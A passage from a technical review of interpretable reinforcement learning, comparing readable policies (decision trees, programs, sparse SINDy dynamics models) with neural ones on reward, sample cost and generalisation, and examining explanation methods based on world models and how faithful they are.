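where d is the depth, L_V and L_Q limit how fast the optimal values change between states, and c < 1 is the factor by which every condition shrinks its region of states. The proof treats c as shrinking the region's diameter, which is optimistic with five quantities. Cutting a five-dimensional cube in half along one axis shortens its diagonal by only 8%, and after four such cuts along different axes it still has 63% of its length. With c = ½, the formula would assume 6%. The bound also applies to the best program of a given depth, which the search may not find.

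*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour in video games, but its rules choose between skills that are neural networks. In the most readable version, a person or a language model writes the rules before training, which then changes only the skills. A reader can see why the agent decided to surface its submarine, for example, but not how it steers to the surface.

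### Comparing the approaches

| Method | What training changes | Guarantee | Experience used |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | All splits and leaves, by an approximate gradient | The trained tree is the final tree | 1 million steps per run |
| Gated polynomials | Coefficients and gates, guided by a neural critic | The policy is a polynomial from the chosen library | Live interaction, with varying system parameters |
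| Genetic programming (Hein) | Formulas, by evolution | The policy is a formula | Recorded trajectories |
| BASIL | Rules, by evolution | No more rules than the user allows | Live interaction, with seconds of computing per task |
| Iterative bounding MDPs | A network's questions and actions | The network converts exactly to a tree | Live interaction, but questions take no environment steps |
| ProRL | Program structure and weights, by search | Limited depth, and a bound for the best program | 100 to 10,000 episodes per problem |

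None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best policy of its kind. Their sample counts are also hard to compare. An episode of ProRL schedules every operation of every job, which takes 225 decisions on the smallest problems in the table and 2,000 on the largest. Its 100-episode budget therefore amounts to between 22,500 and 200,000 decisions, and its full budget to between 2.25 million and 20 million.

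SYMPOL and the gated polynomials avoid distillation, but both learned from the full environment in these experiments. Each can replace the neural policy in a standard algorithm, so an engineer could also train either one inside a sparse surrogate. For example, SINDy-RL trains its policy with PPO. Replacing the policy network with a SYMPOL tree would make both the dynamics model and the policy readable without distillation.

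## What does interpretability cost in reward and in samples?

Requiring an agent to be readable can lower its final reward and change how many steps in the full environment it needs to get there. Either effect can occur without the other. SINDy-RL's sparse dynamics model saved samples even though its policy was a neural network, while a tree distilled from a network may match the network's reward but requires training the network first.

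### Reward across tasks

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared about 40,000 small policies on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object positions as inputs. They distilled trained neural experts from a public collection into linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees (where each test uses a weighted sum of several variables) and small neural networks.

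Kohler and colleagues used two proxies to measure readability without recruiting people. A policy's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it, and its computing time per step stands for the effort of working out one action by hand. Both depend on how the policy is programmed, so they first "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, writing out every multiplication and comparison in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts user studies in which people rated trees of different sizes differently.

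When readability was measured by computing time, trees scored as more readable than neural networks, in line with other user studies. A compact network could score as more readable than a tree when the measure was size. As a further check, Kohler and colleagues measured how long a solver took to verify random properties of the neural networks. Verification took longer for networks that scored worse on these proxies for readability.

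Both proxies count operations and ignore what the operations mean. For example, the paper prints a linear policy for Mountain Car, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. The policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Coast | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 |

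Subtracting the first score from the third shows that pushing right scores higher than pushing left when v > 0.013 + 0.044x. At the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.52, that threshold is −0.01, which is close to zero because velocity ranges from −0.07 to 0.07. The policy therefore pushes roughly in the direction the car is already moving, and it coasts only when the car is moving quickly to the right. A policy with the same nine coefficients shuffled would be the same size and run at the same speed, but it would probably have no such explanation.

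Kohler and colleagues found that the type of policy with the best trade-off between readability and reward depended on the task, whichever proxy for readability they used. A small neural network did best on Lunar Lander, and a tree did best on Pong. Lunar Lander policies could be made more readable up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game, perhaps because simpler policies are less likely to overfit. No policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables.

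"Solved" is a lenient standard here because Kohler and colleagues lowered some thresholds they found too restrictive. Half-Cheetah counts as solved at 3,000, while the network that Ringer and Tokic distilled scored 8,898. The distilled policies fell well short of their experts on average on the robots and the Atari games. However, distillation can miss the best small policy, so these gaps may overstate how much reward a policy must give up to be readable.

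### A problem where the cost is zero

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that every maze with k obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal policy in the form of a tree of depth O(log k + 2^d). In other words, the depth grows at most in proportion to that sum. For a flat maze, the construction works as follows:

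1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and add two lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles.
2. Compute the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. Given the agent's position, find its rectangle by binary search over the lines. This takes a number of tests proportional to log k.
4. For each of the rectangle's four corners, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Head for the corner with the smallest total.

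The proof mainly shows that some shortest path always runs from the agent to one of these corners and then from corner to corner. Inside a rectangle, the total path length through each corner is a linear function of the agent's position, so one linear test can compare two corners. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which explains the second term of the bound.

The theorem assumes that the obstacles are axis-aligned boxes and that the engineer knows where they are. The agent moves one grid cell at a time, every move carries the same penalty, and every move succeeds. The result still holds if moves fail at random and leave the agent in place, provided the probability of failure is the same everywhere. The trees are oblique, meaning their nodes may test weighted sums, and people find them harder to read than ordinary trees. Because the map is known, the theorem doesn't address how many samples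 are needed.

The depth also makes the tree look more readable than it is. With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. A person could follow the roughly 20 tests needed for each decision, which consist of two binary searches of eight tests each and three comparisons of corners. But the lines create more than 40,000 rectangles, and the tree in the proof needs a separate branch for each one outside the obstacles. By Kohler and colleagues' proxies, the tree would do well on time per step and badly on size. In higher dimensions, even the depth becomes a problem. Half-Cheetah has 17 state variables, and with that many dimensions the term 2^d alone is 131,072.

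### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Lower reward in training might be acceptable if readable policies performed better in new conditions. Verma and colleagues reported that their TORCS driving programs completed unfamiliar tracks where the neural policies crashed. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) argues that this and similar comparisons unnecessarily disadvantage the neural networks.

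They suspected that the programs handled sharper turns because they drove more slowly. To test this, they halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained new networks. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages are the share of networks that learned the training track and then completed a new one, out of all those that learned the training track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
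|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

So a network can generalise on these tracks, but training one is unreliable. With the cautious reward, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. Caution also can't fully explain why a driver generalises, because the program was 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-1 and still completed both new tracks in all three runs.

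In Karel, a grid world, the programs could sense only the cells around the agent, while one of the original neural baselines received the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, plus its own last action. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells, the network kept a perfect score on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. Both the network and the programs failed on the large version of the fifth task, harvesting.

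In the third test, getting a car out of a parking space, policies in the form of small state machines succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of cases with a tighter space. The networks succeeded in 86% of training cases and 18% of the tighter ones. But two of the 30 state machines, and none of the networks, solved all 100 of the tighter cases.

Some of the advantage of programs therefore seems to come from using few inputs, which a network can do too. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest testing programs on tasks that need a data structure, such as a maze with few walls where the agent must remember which cells it has visited. On this task, a search guided by a language model produced a standard algorithm, breadth-first search, that solved mazes of 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 cells. A recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11 out of 1. The comparison favored the program, because breadth-first search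 assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and the algorithm probably appeared many times in the language model's training data.

### Counting the samples

A distilled policy can't need fewer samples than its teacher, because the teacher has to be trained first. Kohler and colleagues collected another 50,000 or 100,000 steps for each distillation. If the teacher had needed a million steps, the readable policy would require 5% to 10% more. SINDy-RL avoids these extra steps by distilling inside its learned dynamics model, so it can produce a readable policy and still keep the samples saved by using that model.

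Training a readable policy directly requires no teacher, but the search is harder. Kohler and colleagues cite the argument that finding a readable policy for a large problem resembles program synthesis, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The harder search takes more computation, but it takes more samples only if the candidate policies have to run in the full environment, as SYMPOL's trees did, unlike the formulas in Hein's genetic search.

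A readable dynamics model is different because it can reduce the number of real steps directly. The reason is statistical. Suppose a library has d columns, rescaled to an average square of 1 and uncorrelated with one another. With N samples and noise of typical size σ, least squares estimates each coefficient with a typical error of σ/√N. A false term should have a coefficient of zero, but with many false terms, a few will come out large by chance. The largest is about

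$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{N}}$$

To keep a true term with coefficient c and drop the false ones, we can set the threshold at c/2. The largest false coefficient must then be smaller than c/2, which requires

$$N > \frac{8\,\sigma^2\ln d}{c^2}$$

Going from 100 candidate terms to 10,000 only doubles this number, because ln d rises from 4.6 to 9.2. Once the regression has found the s true terms, it only has to estimate their coefficients. Each coefficient adds σ²/N to the mean squared error of the predictions, so the total is sσ²/N, compared with dσ²/N if every term stays in. The number of samples needed to keep the error constant is therefore proportional to s. When the regression has to select the terms and estimate their coefficients at the same time, the usual guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to s ln d.

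This calculation needs at least as many samples as columns, since the columns can't all be uncorrelated with fewer. Methods such as the LASSO extend the result to larger libraries if the columns are nearly uncorrelated. The true equation must also be sparse in the chosen library, and its coefficients must not be too small. Arora and colleagues' Cart Pole model kept nearly half of its coefficients, so sparsity can explain little of the saving there.

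An agent's own data often violates the condition on correlation, as when a policy ties the throttle to the speed. Theorists usually measure the effect as regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that an agent may keep losing reward at a constant rate even if some policy would collect well-conditioned data, because it has to find that policy first. An agent that starts with such a policy has regret of order s^(2/3)N^(2/3) over N episodes, without the library's size as a factor. *A Doubly Robust Approach to Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2024) removes the need for this policy, but its regret bound is divided by an eigenvalue that is small when the data separate the features poorly, so such data still weaken the bound.

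### A bound for sparse dynamics

Maran and colleagues study a setting closer to SINDy, where the next state is a sparse combination of library functions plus noise. Their agent knows the reward function. It keeps a set of all the models that are still plausible given the data, and acts as if the most favourable one were true. If that model is right, the agent earns a high reward. If not, the agent gets data that helps to rule it out. Over K episodes of H steps, the regret is at most

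$$R_K \le \tilde{O}\!\left(H^2\,\chi\,p_S\sqrt{d_0\,d\,K}\right)$$

Here p_S is the number of state variables, d is the size of the library, d₀ is the largest number of non-zero terms in any equation, and χ depends on the noise. The tilde means the bound omits logarithmic factors.

As the statistics above suggest, the excess prediction error of the regression inside the algorithm grows with the number of non-zero terms, d₀, and only logarithmically with most other quantities. But the regret bound still contains the square root of the library size, d. The average loss per episode is R_K/K, so to guarantee a given average, K has to grow in proportion to d₀d, and doubling the library doubles the number of episodes required. Sparsity still helps. If 100 of 10,000 terms matter, the guarantee requires 100 times fewer episodes than if all of them did.

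The square root remains because the agent has to find good actions as well as predict. Suppose each of d actions switches on a different library function and only one function leads to a reward. Each try then tests one function, and the agent may have to try nearly all of them. In a regression on well-mixed data, every sample tests all the functions at once. Maran and colleagues point out that nobody can remove this dependence on d in general, even in sparse linear bandits, a simpler problem where actions don't affect later states.

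For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the noise factor χ is about 0.8/σ, so the bound gets worse as the system becomes more predictable. With no noise, χ is infinite. Mountain Car's standard simulator is deterministic, so the theorem doesn't cover the task on which Arora and colleagues reported their largest savings.

If the library can't express the dynamics exactly, a second term appears:

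$$H^2\,p_S\,\sqrt{d}\;K\,\xi_\infty$$

where ξ∞ is the library's largest error. This term is proportional to K, so the guarantee allows the agent to lose reward at a constant rate forever. Adding functions to the library reduces ξ∞ but increases √d. A library four times as large has to halve the error just to break even.

The algorithm is too slow to run in practice, so Maran and colleagues also built OSCAR, which combines SINDy with SAC and trains the agent on models drawn at random from the plausible set. In tests with ten random seeds, OSCAR learned faster than SAC, Dreamer-v3 and plain SINDy with SAC on swing-up and on Acrobot, a two-link arm. Only OSCAR completed the Mountain Car task.

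Plain SINDy's failure there is surprising because Arora and colleagues succeeded with the same combination. The training schedules differ, and Maran and colleagues allowed only five simulated episodes per real one. They blame a lack of exploration. The agent receives a positive reward only at the top of the hill, so even a perfect equation doesn't help if the agent never reaches the top in simulation.

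### Readability or prior knowledge?

Sparse models may save samples because the engineer put correct knowledge into the library, and not because anyone can read them. Suppose an engineer fits the vehicle's acceleration with the variables p = 3v + u and q = v − 2u instead of speed and throttle. The result is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.143\,p - 0.929\,q$$

This equation makes exactly the same predictions as the original, although it is much harder to read because neither term corresponds to drag or throttle. It too has two coefficients, so two noise-free samples are enough to fit it. Conversely, the linear models that Zolman and colleagues tried on swing-up were simpler than the quadratic ones but failed because they had the wrong form.

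I think this explains most of the largest savings, such as those on Mountain Car, where the library already contained the right cosine. Prior knowledge can also help without any equation discovery. In *Physics-informed reinforcement learning for motion control of a fish-like swimming robot*, an agent first learned to steer a Chaplygin sleigh, a simple mechanical system whose parameters the researchers had fitted to the swimmer's motion, and then continued training in a fluid simulation. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Partial Dynamics Knowledge* (Alharbi, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2023) studies the same idea for Q-learning, where the agent knows part of the dynamics beforehand or can learn it efficiently.

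But sparse regression reduces how much the engineer has to know. They can list 100 candidate terms without knowing which three belong, and the sample requirement includes a logarithm because the regression has to find those three. A readable form also makes knowledge easier to add. An engineer who suspects that drag grows with the square of speed can add one column to the library, but there is no equally simple way to add this to a neural network's weights. Programs have a similar advantage, and Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that a ready-made test for whether the car is close to an object could save samples in the parking task.

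A fairer experiment would give a neural model the same library columns as inputs, the same reward function and the same limits on the state. Another would keep the library but skip the thresholding, so that every term stays in the equation. If either version saved as many samples as the sparse model, the savings would come from the library rather than from sparsity. Zolman and colleagues' neural baseline partly meets the conditions of the first experiment, since it had the same limits on the state.

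### Savings without a readable model

In *HydroGym*, a collection of simulated flow-control tasks that supplied three of SINDy-RL's test environments, Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025) trained neural policies on one flow and then continued training them on another. Policies moved to a higher Reynolds number, or from a round cylinder to a square one, needed about half as many episodes as policies trained from scratch. Moving policies from two dimensions to three reduced computation by 50–60%.

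These figures exclude training on the first flow, just as a distillation budget can exclude training the teacher. If training on the first flow takes as many episodes as training on a new one from scratch, and the first policy has no other use, transfer to one new flow takes 1.5 times as many episodes in total as training on it from scratch. The totals are equal at two new flows, and transfer saves episodes from the third. But a two-dimensional simulation takes much less computation than a three-dimensional one, so transfer from two dimensions to three can save computation even on the first new flow.

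Lagemann and colleagues also used simulators that can compute how a small change in an action alters the flow. With this information, PPO needed at least 45% fewer interactions in a turbulent channel and at least 65% fewer training iterations in a two-dimensional turbulent flow. These reductions, about 1.8× and 2.9×, are well below those reported for SINDy-RL, although the tasks differ. The method requires a simulator that supports these calculations, which can become unstable in strongly turbulent flows.

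In the 2025 preprint, policies performed only modestly on a new flow without further training. The 2026 Nature version, *The HydroGym reinforcement learning platform for fluid dynamics*, reports a much stronger result. According to Michigan Engineering's *HydroGym trains, assesses AI for actively controlling fluid dynamics*, the team trained a controller that reduced friction in a channel between two flat walls by moving air through small holes, then applied it to a section of a simulated aircraft wing without retraining. Friction on the wing fell by 38% and total drag by 11%. Training in the channel was 100 times faster and 10,000 times cheaper than training on the wing would have been.

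The controller needed no training steps on the wing, so a ratio of real steps would be infinite. The factor of 10,000 compares the computation needed for two simulations, so it isn't comparable to SINDy-RL's savings in steps. Still, it shows that an unreadable policy can avoid nearly all the computationally demanding training if an engineer knows of a simpler system with similar physics. Lagemann and colleagues believe that their agents learn principles that hold across many flows. Because the policies are neural networks, they have to infer this from how well the policies transfer and what the controlled flows look like. If the policies were short formulas, an engineer could compare the one for the channel with one trained on the wing and see which terms they share.

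## How can a learned model explain why an agent acted?

The controller that reduced drag on the simulated wing is a neural network, but a dynamics model can still help to explain its individual actions. An engineer runs the chosen action and an alternative in the model and compares the results. This gives a contrastive explanation of why the agent chose that action rather than the alternative. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the agent to choose the alternative.

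### Comparing two rollouts

Suppose the vehicle is standing still and its agent opens the throttle fully. For time steps of 0.1 seconds, the vehicle's equation is approximately

$$v_{k+1} = 0.95\,v_k + 0.2\,u_k$$

Let the reward at each step be −(v − 1)², computed from the new speed. The model then gives these two rollouts:

| Action for three steps | Speeds | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | 0.20, 0.39, 0.57 | −1.20 |
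| Coasting | 0, 0, 0 | −3.00 |

Full throttle earns 1.80 more than coasting because it brings the vehicle over halfway to its target speed, while coasting leaves it at rest. An engineer can understand this explanation without looking inside the policy.

We can also ask from what speed the agent would rather coast. Take a planner that looks one step ahead and can only coast or open the throttle fully. Coasting leads to a speed of 0.95v and full throttle to 0.95v + 0.2. Coasting is better if its result is closer to 1, which happens when the midpoint of the two speeds is above 1:

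$$0.95\,v + 0.1 > 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v > 0.947$$

The answer depends on the planner as well as the vehicle. A planner that compared three steps of full throttle with three steps of coasting would switch to coasting at 0.87, because three steps at full throttle from there would overshoot the target.

The same comparison works for whole policies. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) describes an earlier method in which a user supplies an alternative policy and a learned model predicts the outcomes of both that policy and the agent's. *TalkToAgent* (2025) accepts vaguer requests, such as to show what a more conservative controller would have done.

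Both rollouts must have the same conditions, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the same-world constraint. Suppose a slope that the agent can't observe sometimes reduces the vehicle's acceleration by 0.3. After one step, full throttle gives a speed 0.20 higher than coasting, with or without the slope. But a world model that samples the hidden conditions at random for each rollout might put only the coasting vehicle on the slope. The difference would then be 0.23, and the extra 0.03 would be wrongly attributed to the throttle. To avoid this, one first infers the hidden conditions from what really happened, then changes only the action and predicts again.

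According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods in reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Most of the evidence below also comes from games, so it is of limited use for judging how well these explanations would help an engineer who works with a physical machine.

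### Following the effects to the reward

Two rollouts show how much better one action is than another, but not how it affects the reward. With one state variable, how it does so is obvious. In a strategy game, an action may increase the reward only through a long series of effects.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, represent these effects as a graph, which they call an action influence model. Each arrow runs from one variable to another and belongs to an action. Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. The agent is model-free, and the explanations come from a separate model:

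1. A person draws the graph by hand.
2. While the agent trains, regressions learn how each variable depends on the variables that point to it, with a separate equation for each action. Each transition updates only the equations for the action taken.
3. For a "why" question, a program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the first variable on this causal chain, the reward variables and the variables just before them, and skips the rest.
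4. For a "why not" question, it uses the equations to simulate the chain for the rejected action, and reports only what differs.

When the user asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the program answers that building supply depots is more desirable because having more of them helps the agent reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The program bases this answer on a comparison between the one existing depot and the preferred number, three. But depots and barracks both serve that goal by increasing the number of allied units, so the answer doesn't really explain why depots are the better choice.

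Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, split evenly into four groups. One group only watched videos of the agent. The others could also ask questions, and received either the names of relevant variables, causal explanations or a more detailed causal version. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16. The average score was 10.9 with causal explanations, 9.0 with relevant variables and 8.5 with no explanation. The causal group's advantage over each of the other two was statistically significant. The group given the detailed version averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than the score with relevant variables or with no explanation. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups.

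The same researchers acknowledge a more basic limitation in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The equations describe the environment and not the policy, so the explanations show why an action would be good, but not why the agent chose it. They therefore added a small decision tree that imitates the policy, and limited each explanation to variables that appear in both the tree's tests and the causal chain.

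They also added a recurrent network that predicts which later action the current one makes possible. They got the idea from 30 people's 240 written explanations of the agent's behaviour, many of which referred to future actions. For example, an explanation from the new program might be that the agent is training a marine because it has fewer than the optimal 18 allied units and needs them to attack.

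The tree predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the equations did on all six test tasks, but the size of the improvement varied. It reached 97% on Cart Pole, compared with 86% for the best equations, and 73% on Lunar Lander, compared with 72%. A study with 90 people then compared the two kinds of explanation in three scenarios built in StarCraft II. The table shows the share of correct answers:

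| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | With tree and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescue a unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations were significantly better than the causal chains only in the third scenario, where participants chose their own next action to help the agent instead of predicting the agent's next action. A person can do this well by understanding the task, so the largest improvement is weaker evidence that people understood the agent.

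### Learning the graph from data

Drawing the graph by hand is feasible for nine variables but not for a large system. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn it from the agent's transitions. The inputs are the current state variables and actions, and the outputs are the next state variables and other results, such as a crash. Their method has three stages:

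1. For each input and output, test whether the input still helps to predict the output when all the other inputs are known. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. For each output, train a neural network that receives only the inputs with arrows to it. The network gives each state variable an influence weight that depends on the action.
3. To explain an action, simulate several steps under the agent's policy, keep the arrows with large enough weights, and highlight every path to the reward.

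The first stage has the same problem with feedback as SINDy. In a log recorded under the policy u = 1 − v, the speed and the throttle determine each other, so neither improves a prediction that already uses the other. The test would remove both arrows into the next speed, which would then appear to have no cause.

In the second stage, the network computes a vector q from the action and learns a vector k_i for each state variable. The influence weight of variable i is

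$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{k_i\cdot q}}{1+\sum_j e^{k_j\cdot q}}$$

where the sum covers all state variables with arrows to the output. The action's own weight is 1 divided by the same denominator, so the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each variable's contribution by its weight and adds the results to make its prediction. A small weight therefore doesn't always mean a small effect. A weight of 0.1 on a contribution of 20 adds 2, while a weight of 0.9 on a contribution of 1 adds only 0.9. A threshold on the weights would keep the second variable and might drop the first.

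In a test environment with misleading correlations and a known graph, the method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Using only the influence weights, without independence tests, it recovered 90.0%. On a StarCraft II task, the version without tests also produced false explanations, such as that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to a trained Lunar Lander policy, using 150,000 recorded steps. The resulting causal chain is easy to follow. The engines change the craft's speed and rotation, which then change its distance from the target and its tilt. The method found no causes for whether the craft came to rest, because the data contained too few opportunities to detect them. Yu and colleagues conclude that coming to rest wasn't an important consideration for the agent. This doesn't follow, because failing to find causes in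 such limited data doesn't show what mattered to the agent.

Agents trained with the causal model, using PPO on short simulated rollouts, did about as well as those trained with dense neural models that could use every input, so the sparse graph made little difference to reward on these tasks. Compared with PPO without a model, the causal-model agents learned faster on Cart Pole and on Lunar Lander with discrete actions, and earned more on the StarCraft II task. On Lunar Lander with continuous actions, all the methods earned similar returns.

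### Reconstructing the state the agent needed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to show users what would have had to be different for an agent to choose another action. The method starts with DreamerV3, whose world model predicts the next state, and adds a reverse world model that predicts the previous one. When a user names the action that the agent should have taken, the forward model predicts the state that action would have led to. The reverse model then generates an image of an earlier state from which the agent might have taken that action. The reverse model trains alongside the agent on the same recorded sequences, in reverse order and without the rewards.

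Nothing in this procedure directly asks the policy what it would do in the generated state. The policy enters through the data. For transitions recorded under a fixed policy π, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an earlier state s, given the action a and the next state s′:

$$P(s \mid s', a) \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s, a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;P(s)$$

Among the states that could have led to s′, the reverse model should therefore favour common ones in which the agent tends to take that action. But this works only if more than one state could have led to s′. If the vehicle coasts from a standstill, its next speed is 0, and the only possible earlier speed is also 0. An exact reverse model would return the standstill, where the agent opened the throttle, instead of a speed above 0.947.

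Singh and colleagues tested the images on 70 people recruited online. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios, each with a different change to the robot's surroundings. They had to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so random guessing would succeed 6% of the time. All participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had expected, while the other 33 saw only the video and snapshots.

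| Change | Correct with images | Correct without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% | 11.9 |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% | 12.8 |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% | 4.4 |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% | 7.0 |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% | 5.1 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the images divided by the odds without them. All the differences were statistically significant. People with the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time.

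These are large effects, but participants may not have needed to understand the policy. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents by training each one in a single environment that never changed. The reverse model was therefore trained only on the surroundings in their original state, and its images probably showed them that way. Participants could then find the cause by comparing two pictures. A screenshot from training might have helped just as much, but the control group didn't get one. The researchers also included a snapshot of the moment when the agent first went wrong, and a user at home would have to find that moment alone.

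### When does an explanation match the agent's reasons?

An explanation from a learned model involves the claims that the action would have had the predicted consequences and that the agent chose the action because of them. Comparing the model with the real system tests only the first claim.

Suppose the vehicle has a faulty model-free policy that opens the throttle fully at every speed. At a standstill, the two rollouts are the same as before, and full throttle is still better by 1.80. The comparison is correct, but it played no part in the policy's choice. As *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes, a model-free agent can't predict what its actions will change. To find the fault, an engineer would have to test a speed such as 1.5, where coasting does better in the model's rollouts but the policy still opens the throttle.

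Davoodi and Komeili used about 600,000 recorded steps of a simulated two-legged walker to build a graph of which states lead to which others. They use the graph to find changes that would bring the walker closer to a fall, such as swinging the front leg further and faster. The method is designed to explain the risks facing any agent in that environment. But it would give the same explanation for a cautious agent and a reckless one in the same state, so it can't explain why either acted as it did.

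Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that once an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has been trained, no general method can work out what outcome it intended. For the vehicle, a Q estimate of −1.20 over three steps fits the speeds 0.20, 0.39 and 0.57, but it also fits a constant speed of 0.37, because the estimate contains only the expected reward and not the events that produce it. Yau and colleagues therefore collect the missing information while the agent trains, and prove that the resulting explanations are consistent with the learned Q values.

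The second claim is true by construction if the agent plans with the same model that produces the explanation, even if that model is wrong. In an earlier example, ridge regression fitted the equation −1.25v + 1.25u to data from the policy u = −v. In this model, three steps of full throttle from a standstill earn −1.80, still much better than −3, so the explanation is as convincing as one from the true equation. But the speed above which coasting is better becomes 1.07 instead of 0.947.

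That figure would be a wrong explanation for a model-free agent, but it is exactly right for a one-step planner that uses the faulty model. At a speed of 1, this planner opens the throttle because its model predicts that the speed will stay at 1, when it will actually rise to 1.15. The explanation is wrong about how the vehicle behaves but correct about why the agent acted, so the engineer can use it to find which error to correct.

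A faithful explanation also has to use the planner's reward function, its planning horizon and the alternatives it compared. Many planners add a value estimate from another neural network to account for rewards after the last simulated step. Comparing only the rollouts would then leave out this part of the reason for the action.

Training a policy inside the model gives a weaker guarantee. Yu and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful when the agent has trained with the same causal model. In the StarCraft II task, this model had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers bring in more money in the real game. They attribute the missing arrow to the agent building too few workers for the method to detect the effect. The missing arrow is still informative about the agent, because workers brought in no extra money in its simulated training.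 But the policy is a neural network that doesn't use the model when it acts. If training failed, a policy trained in a perfect model could still always open the throttle.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn causal graphs for trained agents. They say the graphs imitate the policy's behaviour but don't recover its internal reasoning. To test this imitation, they predicted the agent's actions from the variables that point to the action in the graph. The predictions were correct 88.7% of the time on Lunar Lander and 86.0% on a small strategy game, compared with 85.1% and 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. On Cart Pole, the tree did better, with 94.1% against 91.4%. The test covered only states where the graph contained some cause for the action, so the figures don't measure how well the method explains actions in other states.

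Whether people understand an explanation is separate from whether it is faithful. If users of the faulty vehicle were told that it opens the throttle to reach a speed of 1, they would correctly predict full throttle in every low-speed test and might well trust the vehicle more. A faithful explanation would have reduced their trust. In Zhang and colleagues' study, eight experienced players gave high trust ratings to explanations that the researchers themselves say don't show how the agent reasons.

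Prediction tests are more useful if they include states where the explanation could fail. In half of Madumal and colleagues' test clips, the agent's behaviour was new to the participants, who had to combine causal chains they had seen separately. Participants scored slightly lower on these clips. The most direct test of Singh and colleagues' images would be to build the generated state in the simulator, put the agent in it and see whether it takes the action the user wanted. This test needs no participants, but Singh and colleagues don't report running it.

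## What can be found inside neural policies and world models by probing them?

Comparing rollouts can explain an action without looking inside the networks. Other researchers search a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, for familiar quantities such as a speed or a planned route.

### How a latent world model is built

DreamerV3 is a widely used latent world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it performed well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch. Its internal state has two parts, a memory h and a latent vector z. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) gives the core of the model in three equations, where x is the observation and a is the action:

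$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Each time step works as follows:

1. A recurrent network computes the new memory from the old memory, the old latent vector and the last action.
2. An encoder combines the memory with the new observation, often an image, to produce z.
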